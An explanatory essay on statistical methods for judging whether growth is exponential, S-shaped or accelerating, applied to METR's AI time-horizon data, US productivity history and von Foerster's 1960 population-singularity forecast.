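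Those systems span 14 months, or two doublings at METR's rate, so an exponential would dip about 25% below a straight line, which can be less than the uncertainty in a single horizon. The estimated inflection point also falls in the last 7% of the period, where the bias that Sandberg and colleagues describe would put it. The S-curve's average squared error is 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair because METR didn't choose its curve to minimize errors in minutes.

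They give no figure for the ceiling, but on a logistic curve it is twice the level at the inflection point. Their curve has its inflection point in June 2025, at roughly 1.7 hours, so the ceiling is about 3.4 hours. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes two months later, and systems soon passed 3.4 hours.

| Date of METR's estimate | System | 50% time horizon | Multiple of the 3.4-hour ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
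| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours | 1.4 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 3.5 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | about 16 hours | 4.7 |
| November 2026 | best public systems, on new tasks | up to 27 hours | 7.9 |

The May figure appears in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, a newsletter article that also repeats METR's warning about noise at that level. METR published the first estimate in the table seven weeks before the date on Ge and colleagues' preprint. Its confidence interval began at 1 hour 49 minutes, so that estimate alone didn't rule out a 3.4-hour ceiling. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added eleven days after the preprint, began at five hours. The multiples are approximate because the tasks changed, but they are still too large to be consistent with the ceiling.

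Ge and colleagues presented the curve as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast, and accepted that exponential growth might continue. *Position*, a version for the machine-learning conference ICML, has a more confident subtitle, "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially". Its abstract still puts the inflection point in the past.

### Stacked S-curves

In Ge and colleagues' second model, a system's time horizon is the product of two abilities, each following its own S-curve. One is the ability of the base model, which comes from training on large amounts of text. The other is reasoning, which companies began to train explicitly with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. In simplified form, the horizon is base × (1 + c × reasoning), where c sets how much reasoning can add. Ge and colleagues multiply the two because reasoning is of little use without a good base model and makes a good one much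 better.

In their fit, the inflection point for the base model was in November 2024, and the one for reasoning would come in June 2026. Growth could look exponential even though one of its sources was already slowing. This projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. A horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, doubling every seven months, would have grown to only about four hours by February 2026. But Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about twelve hours, far above both projections.

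Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about the product of any number of S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. The product grows exponentially at first, slows as each curve passes its inflection point, and stops growing after the last one. In the theorem, all the component technologies are growing from the beginning, so with five of them the growth rate is five units at first, then four, then three, and so on. On a log chart, the line would bend long before the plateau, and METR's line hasn't bent.

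Breakthroughs that add nothing until someone makes them match a steady exponential better. Suppose an ability starts at 1 and a new breakthrough every two years multiplies it by ten, with each breakthrough's effect following its own S-curve. The inflection points come in years 1, 3, 5 and so on. The table compares this with a case with only three breakthroughs.

| Year | Breakthroughs continue | No more after the third |
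|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 19 | 19 |
| 4 | 189 | 185 |
| 6 | 1,890 | 891 |
| 8 | 18,900 | 998 |

(Each breakthrough multiplies the ability by 1 + 9/(1 + e^(−2(t − T))), where t is the year and T is the year of its inflection point.)

If breakthroughs continue, the ability grows about tenfold every two years, so it doubles in just over seven months. The two worlds differ by only 2% in year 4, but by a factor of 19 in year 8. Someone in year 4 can't tell from the curve which world they are in, because the difference depends on a breakthrough that has barely begun to contribute.

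Ge and colleagues are therefore right that an exponential forecast for AI may depend on new breakthroughs continuing to arrive. They think only knowledge of the field can show whether that is likely. But their claim is hard to test if people can explain any continued growth by adding another S-curve. It becomes testable when forecasters say beforehand which technology will level off and when, as Ge and colleagues did for reasoning.

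### Finding a ceiling in time

Knowing a physical limit helps most in telling exponential growth from an S-curve. A disease can't infect more people than there are. In the simplest epidemic models, it stops spreading once a share 1 − 1/R₀ of the population is immune, where R₀ is the number of people each case infects at the start. If R₀ is 3, that share is two thirds. R₀ is also uncertain early in an epidemic, but researchers can estimate it from similar diseases and from who meets whom, without waiting for the curve to bend.

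A rough estimate of the ceiling can still give a useful date for the inflection point. On a logistic curve, the time left until then is ln(L/y − 1)/k, where L is the ceiling, y is the current value and k is the early growth rate. If k is 40% a year and the quantity has reached a tenth of its ceiling, this is 5.5 years. If the ceiling is ten times higher, it is 11.5 years. A tenfold error in the ceiling moves the date by about 3.3 doubling times, or roughly two years for something that doubles every seven months. However, time horizons have no obvious physical limit.

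It is less clear that knowing the growth rate helps. Sandberg and colleagues took five noisy readings from before the inflection point of an S-curve with a ceiling of 1, estimated the ceiling, and repeated this 500 times. The estimates averaged 0.88 when they also had to estimate the growth rate and 1.04 when they knew it. But their method assumed that any ceiling from 0 to 2 was equally likely, so even without data the average estimate would have been exactly 1. The improvement may come more from that assumption than from knowing the growth rate.

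Someone who doesn't know the limit can watch for a fall in the percentage growth rate, which comes well before the inflection point. In the first comparison of growth curves, the S-curve's growth rate drops from 10% to 8.3% by year 10 and 5.5% by year 20, but the amount it adds each year keeps rising until almost year 20, so someone who looks only at yearly gains would see no slowdown until then.

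A falling percentage growth rate doesn't prove there is a ceiling. Growth may be settling into a slower exponential, as in Castro and colleagues' model, or it may have become linear. Plotting the percentage growth rate against the level helps distinguish logistic from linear growth. Logistic growth gives a straight line that reaches zero at the ceiling, while under linear growth the rate halves each time the level doubles and never reaches zero. The difference is hard to see in the totals near the middle of an S-curve, because the yearly gain stays within about 11% of its maximum between one third and two thirds of the ceiling.

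Time horizons show no sign of a ceiling. The first sign would be a longer doubling time, but theirs has shortened. It was seven months in the trend from 2019 to early 2025, and Kinniment and colleagues put it at about 3.6 months in November 2026.

Forecasters can also refit the curve as new data arrive and keep the old estimates. If the inflection point moves later with every fit and the ceiling stays near twice the latest reading, the fits contain little information about either. Modis suggests fitting the curve several times with different weights on the data points and keeping the highest ceiling, which partly offsets the tendency to guess too low. A ceiling becomes more believable if successive fits agree on it while the percentage growth rate falls. Ge and colleagues' S-curve had a ceiling of about 3.4 hours, which would have had to rise to more than 12 hours in February 2026 and more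 than 27 by November.

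## Testing whether growth is speeding up

On a log chart, the line curves upward when doubling times shorten and downward when they lengthen. Random noise can also make the line curve, and some kinds of noise do so more easily than others.

Doublings are a convenient unit for testing this, because the slope of the line is then the pace of growth in doublings a year.

### Reading errors and accumulating shocks

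Some noise affects only the measurement. If a test happens to suit one AI system, that system's score will be too high, but the error won't carry over to the next system's score. Other noise changes the quantity being measured. If engineers find a cheaper way to make solar panels a year earlier than expected, later improvements start from the lower price.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, write these cases as two equations for y, the logarithm of a technology's cost:

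- Reading errors: y_t = y₀ + μt + e_t
- Accumulating shocks: y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Here μ is the trend per year, and e_t and n_t are random. With reading errors, the series scatters around a fixed line. Accumulating shocks produce what statisticians call a random walk with drift, in which each year starts from wherever the last one ended, so the series has no fixed line to return to.

The table uses the same four random numbers in both equations. The true trend is one doubling a year, and both series start at zero.

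| Year | Random number | Level with reading errors | Growth that year | Level with accumulating shocks | Growth that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | −0.1 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| 3 | +0.1 | 3.1 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| 4 | +0.3 | 4.3 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 1.3 |

With accumulating shocks, growth seems to speed up perfectly smoothly, although the trend never changed.

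The usual formulas for fitting a curve assume that each reading has its own error, which doesn't carry over to the next. If shocks accumulate instead, fitting a curve with them will show far too many accelerations. For 15 evenly spaced readings of a random walk with drift, chance typically produces about 2.7 times as much curvature as the reported standard error suggests. Roughly four in ten such series would show significant curvature on a test meant to have a 5% false positive rate, half of them as accelerations and half as slowdowns. More readings make the problem worse. With 100, the ratio is about seven, and most series would show significant curvature.

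Testing whether the yearly changes are rising is safer, because accumulating shocks make those changes independent. The changes also help show which kind of noise is present. A reading that is too high raises measured growth in one year and lowers it in the next, so reading errors give successive changes a correlation of about −0.5, while accumulating shocks give a correlation of zero. But estimating a correlation takes a lot of data, and many of the series that Farmer and Lafond studied had only 15 or 20 yearly values, too few for formal tests to be much use.

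They compared the two equations by forecasting. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen, including transistors, DNA sequencing and many chemicals. For each year in each series, they used only the data up to that year, estimated the trend from the five latest yearly changes, and forecast up to 20 years ahead, making 6,391 forecasts in all. The random walk did better on average than a fixed line, especially over short periods.

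It also gives a formula for how wrong a forecast is likely to be. If m is the number of past yearly changes and τ the number of years ahead, the expected squared error is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m),

measured in units of the squared yearly noise. The τ comes from shocks that haven't happened yet, and the τ²/m from misjudging the trend. The fraction in front allows for having to estimate the size of the noise as well.

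A forecaster with 16 yearly changes and noise of about 15% a year would typically be off by a factor of about 1.9 when forecasting ten years ahead. If the 15% were only measurement error around a fixed trend line, the forecast would typically be off by a factor of about 1.2.

The real squared errors were about twice as large as this formula predicts. Farmer and Lafond matched them by letting part of each shock carry over into the next year. In the version that fits best, successive yearly changes have a correlation of about 0.45, so a fast year tends to be followed by another. This correlation raises the chance that three yearly growth rates will come in rising order from 17% to about 24%, even if the trend is constant.

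### A squared term in the log

The simplest test for acceleration is to fit y = a + bt + ct² to the log of the series. If c is zero, growth is exponential. If c is positive, the growth rate rises by 2c every year.

If n readings are evenly spaced over w years and have independent errors of typical size s, the standard error of c is about 13.4s/(w²√n), or slightly less when there are few readings. The 13.4 is the square root of 180, which appears because a straight line can match most of t², and the variance of the remainder is w⁴/180.

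With 15 AI systems released over two years and errors of half a doubling (a factor of 1.4), the standard error of c, the coefficient on time squared, is 0.43. An estimate of c must therefore be at least 0.87 to be two standard errors above zero. That corresponds to the pace of progress rising by about 3.5 doublings a year between the start and end of the two years. If the pace averages 3 doublings a year, it has to rise from about 1.3 to 4.7, so the doubling time has to fall from about nine months to two and a half.

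Even an acceleration that large would go undetected half the time, because chance would push half of the estimates below the threshold. The pace would have to rise from 0.6 to 5.4 for an 80% chance of detection.

The test becomes much more sensitive as the period gets longer. This table assumes the same errors, the same average pace and the same rate of new releases.

| Years of data | Systems | Pace at start and end needed for two standard errors | Doubling time at start and end |
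|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | −1.7 to 7.7 | impossible unless ability first falls |
| 2 | 15 | 1.3 to 4.7 | 9.4 to 2.5 months |
| 3 | 23 | 2.1 to 3.9 | 5.8 to 3.0 months |
| 4 | 30 | 2.4 to 3.6 | 5.0 to 3.3 months |

Extending the data from two years to four makes the smallest detectable change almost three times smaller. Halving the errors halves it, and testing twice as many systems in the same two years makes it only 1.4 times smaller. If the noise consists of accumulating shocks, extra readings within the same period hardly help, because the shocks happen no matter how often anyone measures.

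Errors that mainly affect the newest systems are a bigger problem, since they bend the trend line in one direction and more data of the same kind won't remove them. In March 2026 METR corrected a modeling mistake, which shortened recent systems' time horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling, and older systems' by less. Errors in the task lengths may matter too. Alexander Barry's rough correction for them would shorten the strongest systems' horizons by about 30%, or half a doubling, although he couldn't rule out no change or a cut as large as 60%.

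### Trend breaks and the search for a date

Growth may also speed up through a trend break, for example when a new method arrives. The economist Gregory Chow published the standard test for such a break in 1960. It fits one line to the whole log series, then separate lines to the parts before and after the suspected break.

Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the statistician has to compare the improvement with what chance would produce. If S₁ is the sum of squared errors around the single line and S₂ the sum around the two separate lines, the test statistic is

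F = ((S₁ − S₂)/k) / (S₂/(n − p)),

where n is the number of readings, k is how many extra numbers the two lines need (here two, a level and a slope), and p is how many they need in total (four). A large F is evidence of a break.

The test is valid only if the date was chosen without looking at the data. Hansen (1992) gives the example of the 1974 oil shock, which economists associate with a slowdown because output slowed afterwards. Anyone who tests for a break in 1974 has therefore already used the data to choose the date. Someone who looks at a chart and tests the most promising bend has, in effect, tried every date and kept the best one.

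The solution is to search for the date openly and raise the threshold to account for the search. In 1960 Richard Quandt proposed calculating the statistic for every possible date and taking the largest value. Donald Andrews later worked out how large that value tends to get by chance. Hansen's 2012 lecture *Structural Breaks* gives the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate as 12.16 when only one number can change, compared with 6.63 if the date had been fixed beforehand. Chance alone would produce a largest value of at least 12.16 about 1 time in 100, but someone who ignored the search would put the odds at 1 in 2,000.

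Even the corrected threshold can be too low. When Hansen tested a forecasting equation for US output with data from 1960 to 2011, the largest test statistic was 27. Under the standard theory, a value that large should occur by chance less than 1% of the time, but the same search on artificial data without a break produced one 10.6% of the time. The best estimate of the break date was late 1980. One method gave a 90% range from 1979 to 1982, while another gave a range from 1981 to the end of the data.

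Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the search to several breaks. Their tests compare no breaks with a given number of breaks, then one break with two, two with three, and so on.

These searches usually leave out the first and last 15% of the data, because a line fitted to only a few points is unreliable. In a 52-year series, that excludes any break in roughly the last eight years. Hansen notes that the tests have little power near the end of a series, a critical period for forecasting. Andrews designed another test for breaks near the end, which compares the size of the latest errors with those in equally short earlier stretches. It is better suited to finding a recent acceleration, but it still relies on only a few new readings.

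### Forecasting data that the model hasn't seen

A curve with more adjustable numbers always fits known data at least as well as a simpler version of the same curve. To remove this advantage, forecasters can hide some of the data, fit each curve to the rest, and see which one predicts the hidden part better. Chow also proposed a test of this kind, which fits a model to the data before a date chosen in advance and checks whether its errors on the later data are unusually large.

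A simpler model often predicts better. METR normally estimates how steeply success falls as tasks get longer separately for each AI system. Barry hid families of tasks and predicted the results on them. His predictions were most accurate when he used the same steepness for every system, because separate estimates added more noise than information.

Farmer and Lafond's forecasts test more directly whether technologies change pace. If rates of progress changed often, the last few years should have been the best guide to the future. Instead, the forecasts improved as they drew on more history, from four yearly changes up to 16. Over the longest periods, costs also tended to fall slightly more slowly than forecast. These results give reason to doubt that a few fast years mark a lasting acceleration. However, most of the series covered chemicals and other ordinary products, and Farmer and Lafond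 cite studies in which computers improved faster than exponentially over longer periods.

To test whether progress is accelerating, forecasters have to hold out the newest AI systems and predict their performance from the older ones. If they hold out tasks that existing systems have attempted, they are testing how well a model describes those systems.

### Four curves through METR's data

Jonas Moss ran into this problem in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's task results. Like Epoch AI's capability index, his model estimates the systems' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together. It also lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Moss tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time: a straight line, which means exponential growth in time horizons; a quadratic curve, which means superexponential growth; a power law, which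 can bend either way; and an S-curve.

Moss scored all four on how well they predicted results left out of the fit, and the differences were too small to pick a best one. But their forecasts are years apart. The table shows the average forecast date for the 50% time horizon to reach one month and 125 years. Moss chose 125 years because of its role in a forecast of when AI will automate coding.

| Curve for ability | One month | 125 years | 95% range for 125 years |
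|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never | – |

The estimated power law bent upward, so that model, at least, did not support growth slower than exponential. But the straight line's fit was too close to the others' for this to be good evidence of acceleration. Moss also warns that all the ranges are too narrow because he treated the human task times as exact.

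The curves should be easier to tell apart later. On the straight-line model, horizons double every 4.3 months and would be at about six days in November 2027, when the quadratic reaches one month. That fivefold difference is larger than the typical uncertainty in a time horizon, which is often a factor of two either way.

Moss also tried a formula with a singularity at a finite date. He started with a rough guess about that date, and the data hardly changed it. The earlier example with 15 systems shows why. Under hyperbolic growth, the time left until the singularity equals the pace divided by how fast the pace is rising. Suppose the pace averages 3 doublings a year and seems to be rising by 1.73 a year, just enough to be detectable. That puts the singularity 1.73 years after the middle of the two-year period, or about nine months after its end. If the estimated rise is off by one standard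 error, the singularity could instead come two months or two and a half years after the end. If it is off by two, the date could already have passed, or the singularity might never come.

One of the METR staff who replied under the post pointed out that METR's data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, while Moss had used only the newer set, and guessed that the straight line and a slightly upward-bending power law would fit the whole period best. Moss then refitted the curves to all the data. The scores were again nearly equal, although the earlier systems put a visible kink in the trend that no single smooth curve fit well.

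Moss had considered adding a break around the release of o1 because it looked like a better fit on METR's charts. He would then have picked the date from the chart, which Hansen warned about. A valid test would have to account for having searched for the break date, or use a date that someone had proposed before seeing the later results.

Most of the other replies concerned Moss's claim that METR's 80% time horizons were about ten times too long. METR staff answered that their method already accounts for most of the variation between tasks of the same length, and Moss withdrew part of his criticism. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss's horizons were too short because Moss had treated researchers' estimates of task length as measured times. Moss notes that this disagreement moves the forecast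 dates by only about a year, because it shifts the level of the curve and not its growth.

### Recognizing a change in US productivity

The growth rate of US labor productivity, or output per hour of work, changed twice in the late twentieth century, and official forecasters recorded what they believed at the time. *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* (Kahn and Rich, 2006) reports that productivity grew by nearly 3% a year from 1948 to 1973, by 1.5% until 1995, and by about 3% again from 1996. It doubles in about 24 years at the faster rate and 47 years at the slower one.

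Quarterly growth was noisy. Expressed as a yearly rate, it was above 5% or below zero 43% of the time. Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004) note in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* that even over whole years, the typical fluctuation was about as large as the changes in trend. The standard error of an average over n years is about one year's noise divided by √n. A change as large as one year's noise therefore takes four years to reach two standard errors, even for someone who knows the old trend and the date of the change. An 80% chance of detecting the change requires about eight years of data.

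Forecasters in the 1970s took about that long. The president's Council of Economic Advisers estimated trend growth at 2.8% in 1970, 2.4% in 1974, 2.1% in 1977 and 1.5% in 1979. Kahn and Rich report a widely held view that this delay led policymakers to overestimate how fast the economy could grow and to set interest rates too low, contributing to double-digit inflation.

Productivity kept growing slowly while computers spread through offices and factories. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. In response, the economic historian Paul David compared computers with electric power in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. At first, many owners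 replaced the steam engine with one large motor that turned the same shafts and belts. Manufacturing productivity didn't surge until the 1920s. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor, which let owners rearrange the whole factory.

David's comparison looked right a few years later, when productivity growth sped up. But it gives no estimate of how long the delay should be, so it could equally have explained another decade of slow growth. It does show that another important technology, besides steam power, took decades to affect national statistics.

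Forecasters were also slow to recognize the speed-up. The table shows three sources' forecasts of long-run productivity growth, in percent a year, made at the start of each year.

| Source | 1995 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Council of Economic Advisers | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
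| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

In early 1997, a year after growth had picked up, two of the three estimates were lower than in 1995 and the Council's was unchanged. The big change in the estimates came in 2000. The delay was partly due to the data. The growth figures that forecasters saw in the late 1990s were later revised substantially.

Edge and colleagues found that a simple rule closely matches these forecasts. Each year, the new estimate of the trend is the old estimate plus 11.5% of the difference between the latest year's growth and the old estimate. After a lasting change in growth, the estimate closes about a fifth of the gap in two years and half of it in nearly six. Closing 22% of the gap each year would halve that time, but the estimate would fluctuate more when the trend hadn't changed.

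Formal tests gave mixed results even years afterwards. With data up to 2003, Edge and colleagues tested for a single break and found that chance would produce a result as strong as theirs about 10% of the time for nonfarm businesses, and about 1% of the time when they included farms. A test that allows only one break has difficulty detecting a fall followed by a rise. Jimeno, Moral and Saiz (2006), in *Structural Breaks in Labor Productivity Growth*, used Bai and Perron's tests and found at least one break in the US series. When they estimated two, they dated them to about 1973 and between 1996 and 1997. But the standard searches for a break at an unknown date found nothing significant in the same data. The evidence was clearer in durable-goods manufacturing, a narrower part of the economy. Jimeno and colleagues report that Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, found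 strong evidence of both breaks there.

Combining several series also helps. In theory, pay per hour and consumer spending per hour worked should follow the same long-run trend as productivity, but their short-term fluctuations are partly different. Kahn and Rich (2003) found that productivity data alone weren't enough to establish a change of trend. Their model used all three series, along with hours worked, to estimate the probability that the economy was in a fast-growth or a slow-growth period. Given only the data available at the time, it detected the speed-up of the 1990s within two years, before economists had agreed on it. However, they built the model when they already knew that growth had switched between a high and a low rate.

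From mid-2005, the model indicated a return to slow growth because pay was rising slowly. The government then revised the pay figures upward, the signal disappeared, and Kahn and Rich concluded in November 2006 that the trend was still strong. Economists now generally date the next productivity slowdown to the mid-2000s.

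## The population singularity once dated to November 2026

The best-known date for a singularity, Friday, November 13, 2026, came from data on world population, which had grown faster than exponentially for centuries. About 8.3 billion people were alive on that day, according to Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026). Al Bayan's *لماذا حدد علماء في 1960 الـ13 من نوفمبر 2026 لنهاية العالم* reports that the growth rate had fallen to about 0.9% a year by 2023. The formula behind the date seemed accurate for more than thirty years but proved badly wrong.

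### Growth through cooperation

In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published a paper in *Science* whose title gave the predicted date. They collected 24 estimates of world population, covering about 2,000 years, and left out any that seemed copied from one another.

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply until they compete for food and space, which produces an S-curve. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people are different because they can communicate and form coalitions. A large population might protect itself against hazards better than a small one, so its growth rate could rise as it got bigger. They therefore wrote the growth rate as a₀N^(1/k), where N is the population and a₀ and k are numbers estimated from the data. Growth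 is then hyperbolic. Their best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where t is the year. Because the exponent is almost 1, the growth rate doubles whenever the population does, and each doubling takes about half the time that remains.

The fit was good, with a typical error of about 7%, and von Foerster and his two coauthors gave the date a margin of 5.5 years either way. The fitted date, 2026.87, falls in mid-November, and November 13 was von Foerster's birthday. They expected technology to keep people fed, so humanity would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve.

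The paper was partly a joke, though von Foerster never admitted it. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, the historian Alan MacEachern describes how von Foerster wrote the replies to critics himself and nearly published a withering answer to a letter that was also a joke. The forecast was also conditional. Von Foerster and his two co-authors proposed preventing the singularity by cutting the birth rate roughly in half, and the world's birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level.

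### What the critics said

SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) recounts that mathematicians and demographers wrote to *Science* to call the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd". Demographers also pointed out that a population can't double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. That is true, but it would have been little use as a warning, because the formula's doubling time falls to nine months only a year and a half before the predicted date, when there would already be about 120 billion people.

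The National Academies' *World Population Problems*, written when the world had just over three billion people, gives a much tighter limit. At the birth rates of the time, population could not grow much faster than 3.5% a year even if nobody died. Von Foerster's formula requires 3.5% growth by 1998, so anyone in the early 1960s could have worked out that it would fail before the end of the century unless birth rates rose.

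In 1962 the demographer Harold Dorn expected events to prove the forecast wrong in record time, according to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026), but it took longer than he expected.

### The formula against the record

This table compares the formula with modern population estimates, in billions. The formula's growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left.

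| Year | Formula | Recorded population | Formula's growth rate | Recorded growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14.4% | 1.0% |

In 1975 the world had about 13% more people than the formula predicted. A review in *Science* that year used a somewhat lower population estimate but also found that the world was ahead of the formula, according to Blu Radio's *El estudio científico de 1960 que revela la fecha exacta* (2026). Stuart Umpleby's list of articles, *Papers on World Population*, includes his own 1987 article, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". He was right, since population passed five billion that year and the formula gives 4.7 billion.

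Yet the percentage growth rate had peaked in 1963, as IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* notes, only three years after von Foerster's paper. Population stayed ahead of the formula for so long because it had built up a lead during the years of fastest growth. The lead widened until the mid-1970s, when actual growth fell below the formula's rate, and then took about twenty years to disappear. Most accounts say population fell below the formula's prediction around 1993.

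Forecasters in the 1960s and 1970s would have done better with von Foerster's formula than with standard projections, which were repeatedly too low. The economist Javier Birchenall makes this point in an essay described in Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026). The formula's run of good forecasts was therefore poor evidence that it would keep working.

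Later researchers kept the shape of the curve but moved the date of the singularity. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* puts it at 2052, give or take ten years. *Hominid evolution* (2010) puts it at about 2040 and adds that no significant departure from the formula was yet clearly visible. But its version of the formula gives a 2010 population of 8 billion, about 14% above the actual figure of about 7 billion, and a growth rate of 3.3%, nearly three times the actual rate of about 1.2%.

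Another way to check for hyperbolic growth is to plot 1/N, which should fall in a straight line and reach zero at the singularity. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), the physicist Victor Yakovenko found a nearly straight line from 1800 on, pointing to 2030, and the data departed from it only after 2000. But this plot squeezes all large populations together near zero, so recent errors look small. His hyperbolic curve gives 8.5 billion people for 2000, over a third too many. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) uses percentage growth rates instead and places the break from hyperbolic growth about six decades ago.

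Yakovenko also fitted a curve that stays finite and peaks at 8.23 billion people in 2030. The world seems to have passed that number already, although he used World Bank totals, which are slightly lower than the UN's. The UN expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

### Why the acceleration ended

Population growth is the birth rate minus the death rate. A typical western European country in 1800 had about 35 births and 25 to 30 deaths a year for every 1,000 people, according to the National Academies. By the early 1960s, it had 14 to 20 births and 7 to 11 deaths. Demographers call this the demographic transition. Deaths usually fell first, because of sanitation, better food supplies and, later, modern medicine. Births fell after a delay, during which the population grew quickly.

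Poorer countries, which had two thirds of the world's people, went through the first half of the transition much faster because they could import cheap public health measures. Spraying against malaria cost no more than 25 cents per person a year. Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, halved its death rate in less than a decade. Birth rates there and in similar countries had hardly changed, so some populations were growing by more than 3% a year.

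The economic demographer Dean Spears stresses in Popular Science that the boom came from more children surviving, not from parents having more of them. Von Foerster and his colleagues were right that cooperation and technology had raised the growth rate, but technology had done so largely by preventing deaths. That kind of acceleration has to end, because a death rate can't fall below zero, and once most children survived, there were fewer deaths left to prevent. Meanwhile, parents in industrial societies were choosing smaller families. Children there spent years at school instead of helping on a farm, and parents relied on them less in old age.

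### What someone could have seen in 1970

A hyperbola like von Foerster's is simple to test as it unfolds. If the exponent is 1, the growth rate equals one divided by the number of years left until the singularity, so dividing one by the latest growth rate gives the years left. That estimate should fall by one year every year, but for world population it rose.

| Year | Recorded growth rate | Years left | Implied date |
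|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 2.3% | 43 | 2006 |
| 1970 | 2.0% | 50 | 2020 |
| 1975 | 1.8% | 56 | 2031 |
| 2000 | 1.3% | 77 | 2077 |
| 2023 | 0.9% | 111 | 2134 |

Between 1963 and 1970 the implied date moved back 14 years. An observer who noticed this would have had a warning more than two decades before the population fell behind the formula.

It would have been a weak warning, though. Growth in 1970 was still above the 1.7% that the formula gives for that year. Part of the 1963 peak was a rebound from China's famine of 1959 to 1961, so some decline was to be expected. The figures in the table are also modern reconstructions, and the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science that nobody knew at the time that growth had peaked.

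The birth rate gave a better reason for doubt. An observer in 1970 could have found that every country that had industrialized and sent nearly all its children to school had seen a major fall in births. It was uncertain when the poorer countries would follow, and the National Academies feared that rapid population growth might itself prevent them from modernizing. Still, an observer who knew about this demographic transition could have expected the acceleration to end, and could have taken a growth rate that had stopped rising as a sign that the end was near.

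### From people to output

World output also seemed to be heading for infinity. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) finds that from the year 1 to 1973, output grew roughly in proportion to one over the square of the time left before it would become infinite. Whenever the time left halved, population doubled and output quadrupled.

The economist Michael Kremer offered an explanation in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Suppose everyone has the same chance of inventing something, and anyone can copy an invention. Technology then improves at a percentage rate proportional to the population. If most people also live near subsistence, better technology leads to more people instead of richer ones. The population's growth rate is then proportional to its size, which is von Foerster's formula with an exponent of 1. Starting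 from the 2% growth of the early 1960s, the population in this simple version becomes infinite about fifty years later, in the 2010s.

Kremer didn't predict a singularity, because in his extended model population growth slows once people become rich enough, as in the demographic transition. He also tested the main idea on regions that rising seas had cut off from one another around 10,000 BCE. By about 1500, the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, the same order as their land areas and probably their early populations. The people of tiny Flinders Island had died out. This fits the theory well, but there are only five cases, and the regions differed in much besides size.

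The economist Robin Hanson described the same history as a few jumps in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000). In his model, growth is exponential within each era, and the doubling time drops when a new era begins. His fit gave doubling times of 224,000 years for hunting, 909 years for farming and 6.3 years for industry. The last figure means growth of about 11% a year, well above anything the world economy has sustained. If another jump were as large as either of the last two, output would double every nine to sixteen days. Hanson thought this weakly suggested that such an era might begin within a century, but the suggestion rests on only two jumps.

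David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) returned to smooth acceleration but added random shocks that accumulate over time. In its model of world output since 10,000 BCE, growth tends to speed up as output rises. The shocks produce a range of possible dates for infinite output, with a median of 2047. Roodman did not believe that output would become infinite. He also found that growth in recent decades had been slower than his model predicted.

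One would expect that slowdown if the demographic transition broke Kremer's loop. Richer societies no longer produce more people, and so no longer produce more inventors in the same way. In his essay in Slate Star Codex Abridged, Scott Alexander suggests that AI might repair the loop by turning money into researchers. William Nordhaus has looked for signs of an approaching singularity in modern economic data.

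### Smooth curve or a few jumps

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel objects that the early data are too poor to show a smooth hyperbola. Many ancient population figures are little more than guesses, and estimates of ancient output often just multiply those guesses by an assumed income. The acceleration is clearest in the last few centuries. Before that, growth might equally well have been steady for long periods separated by a few jumps, such as the start of farming.

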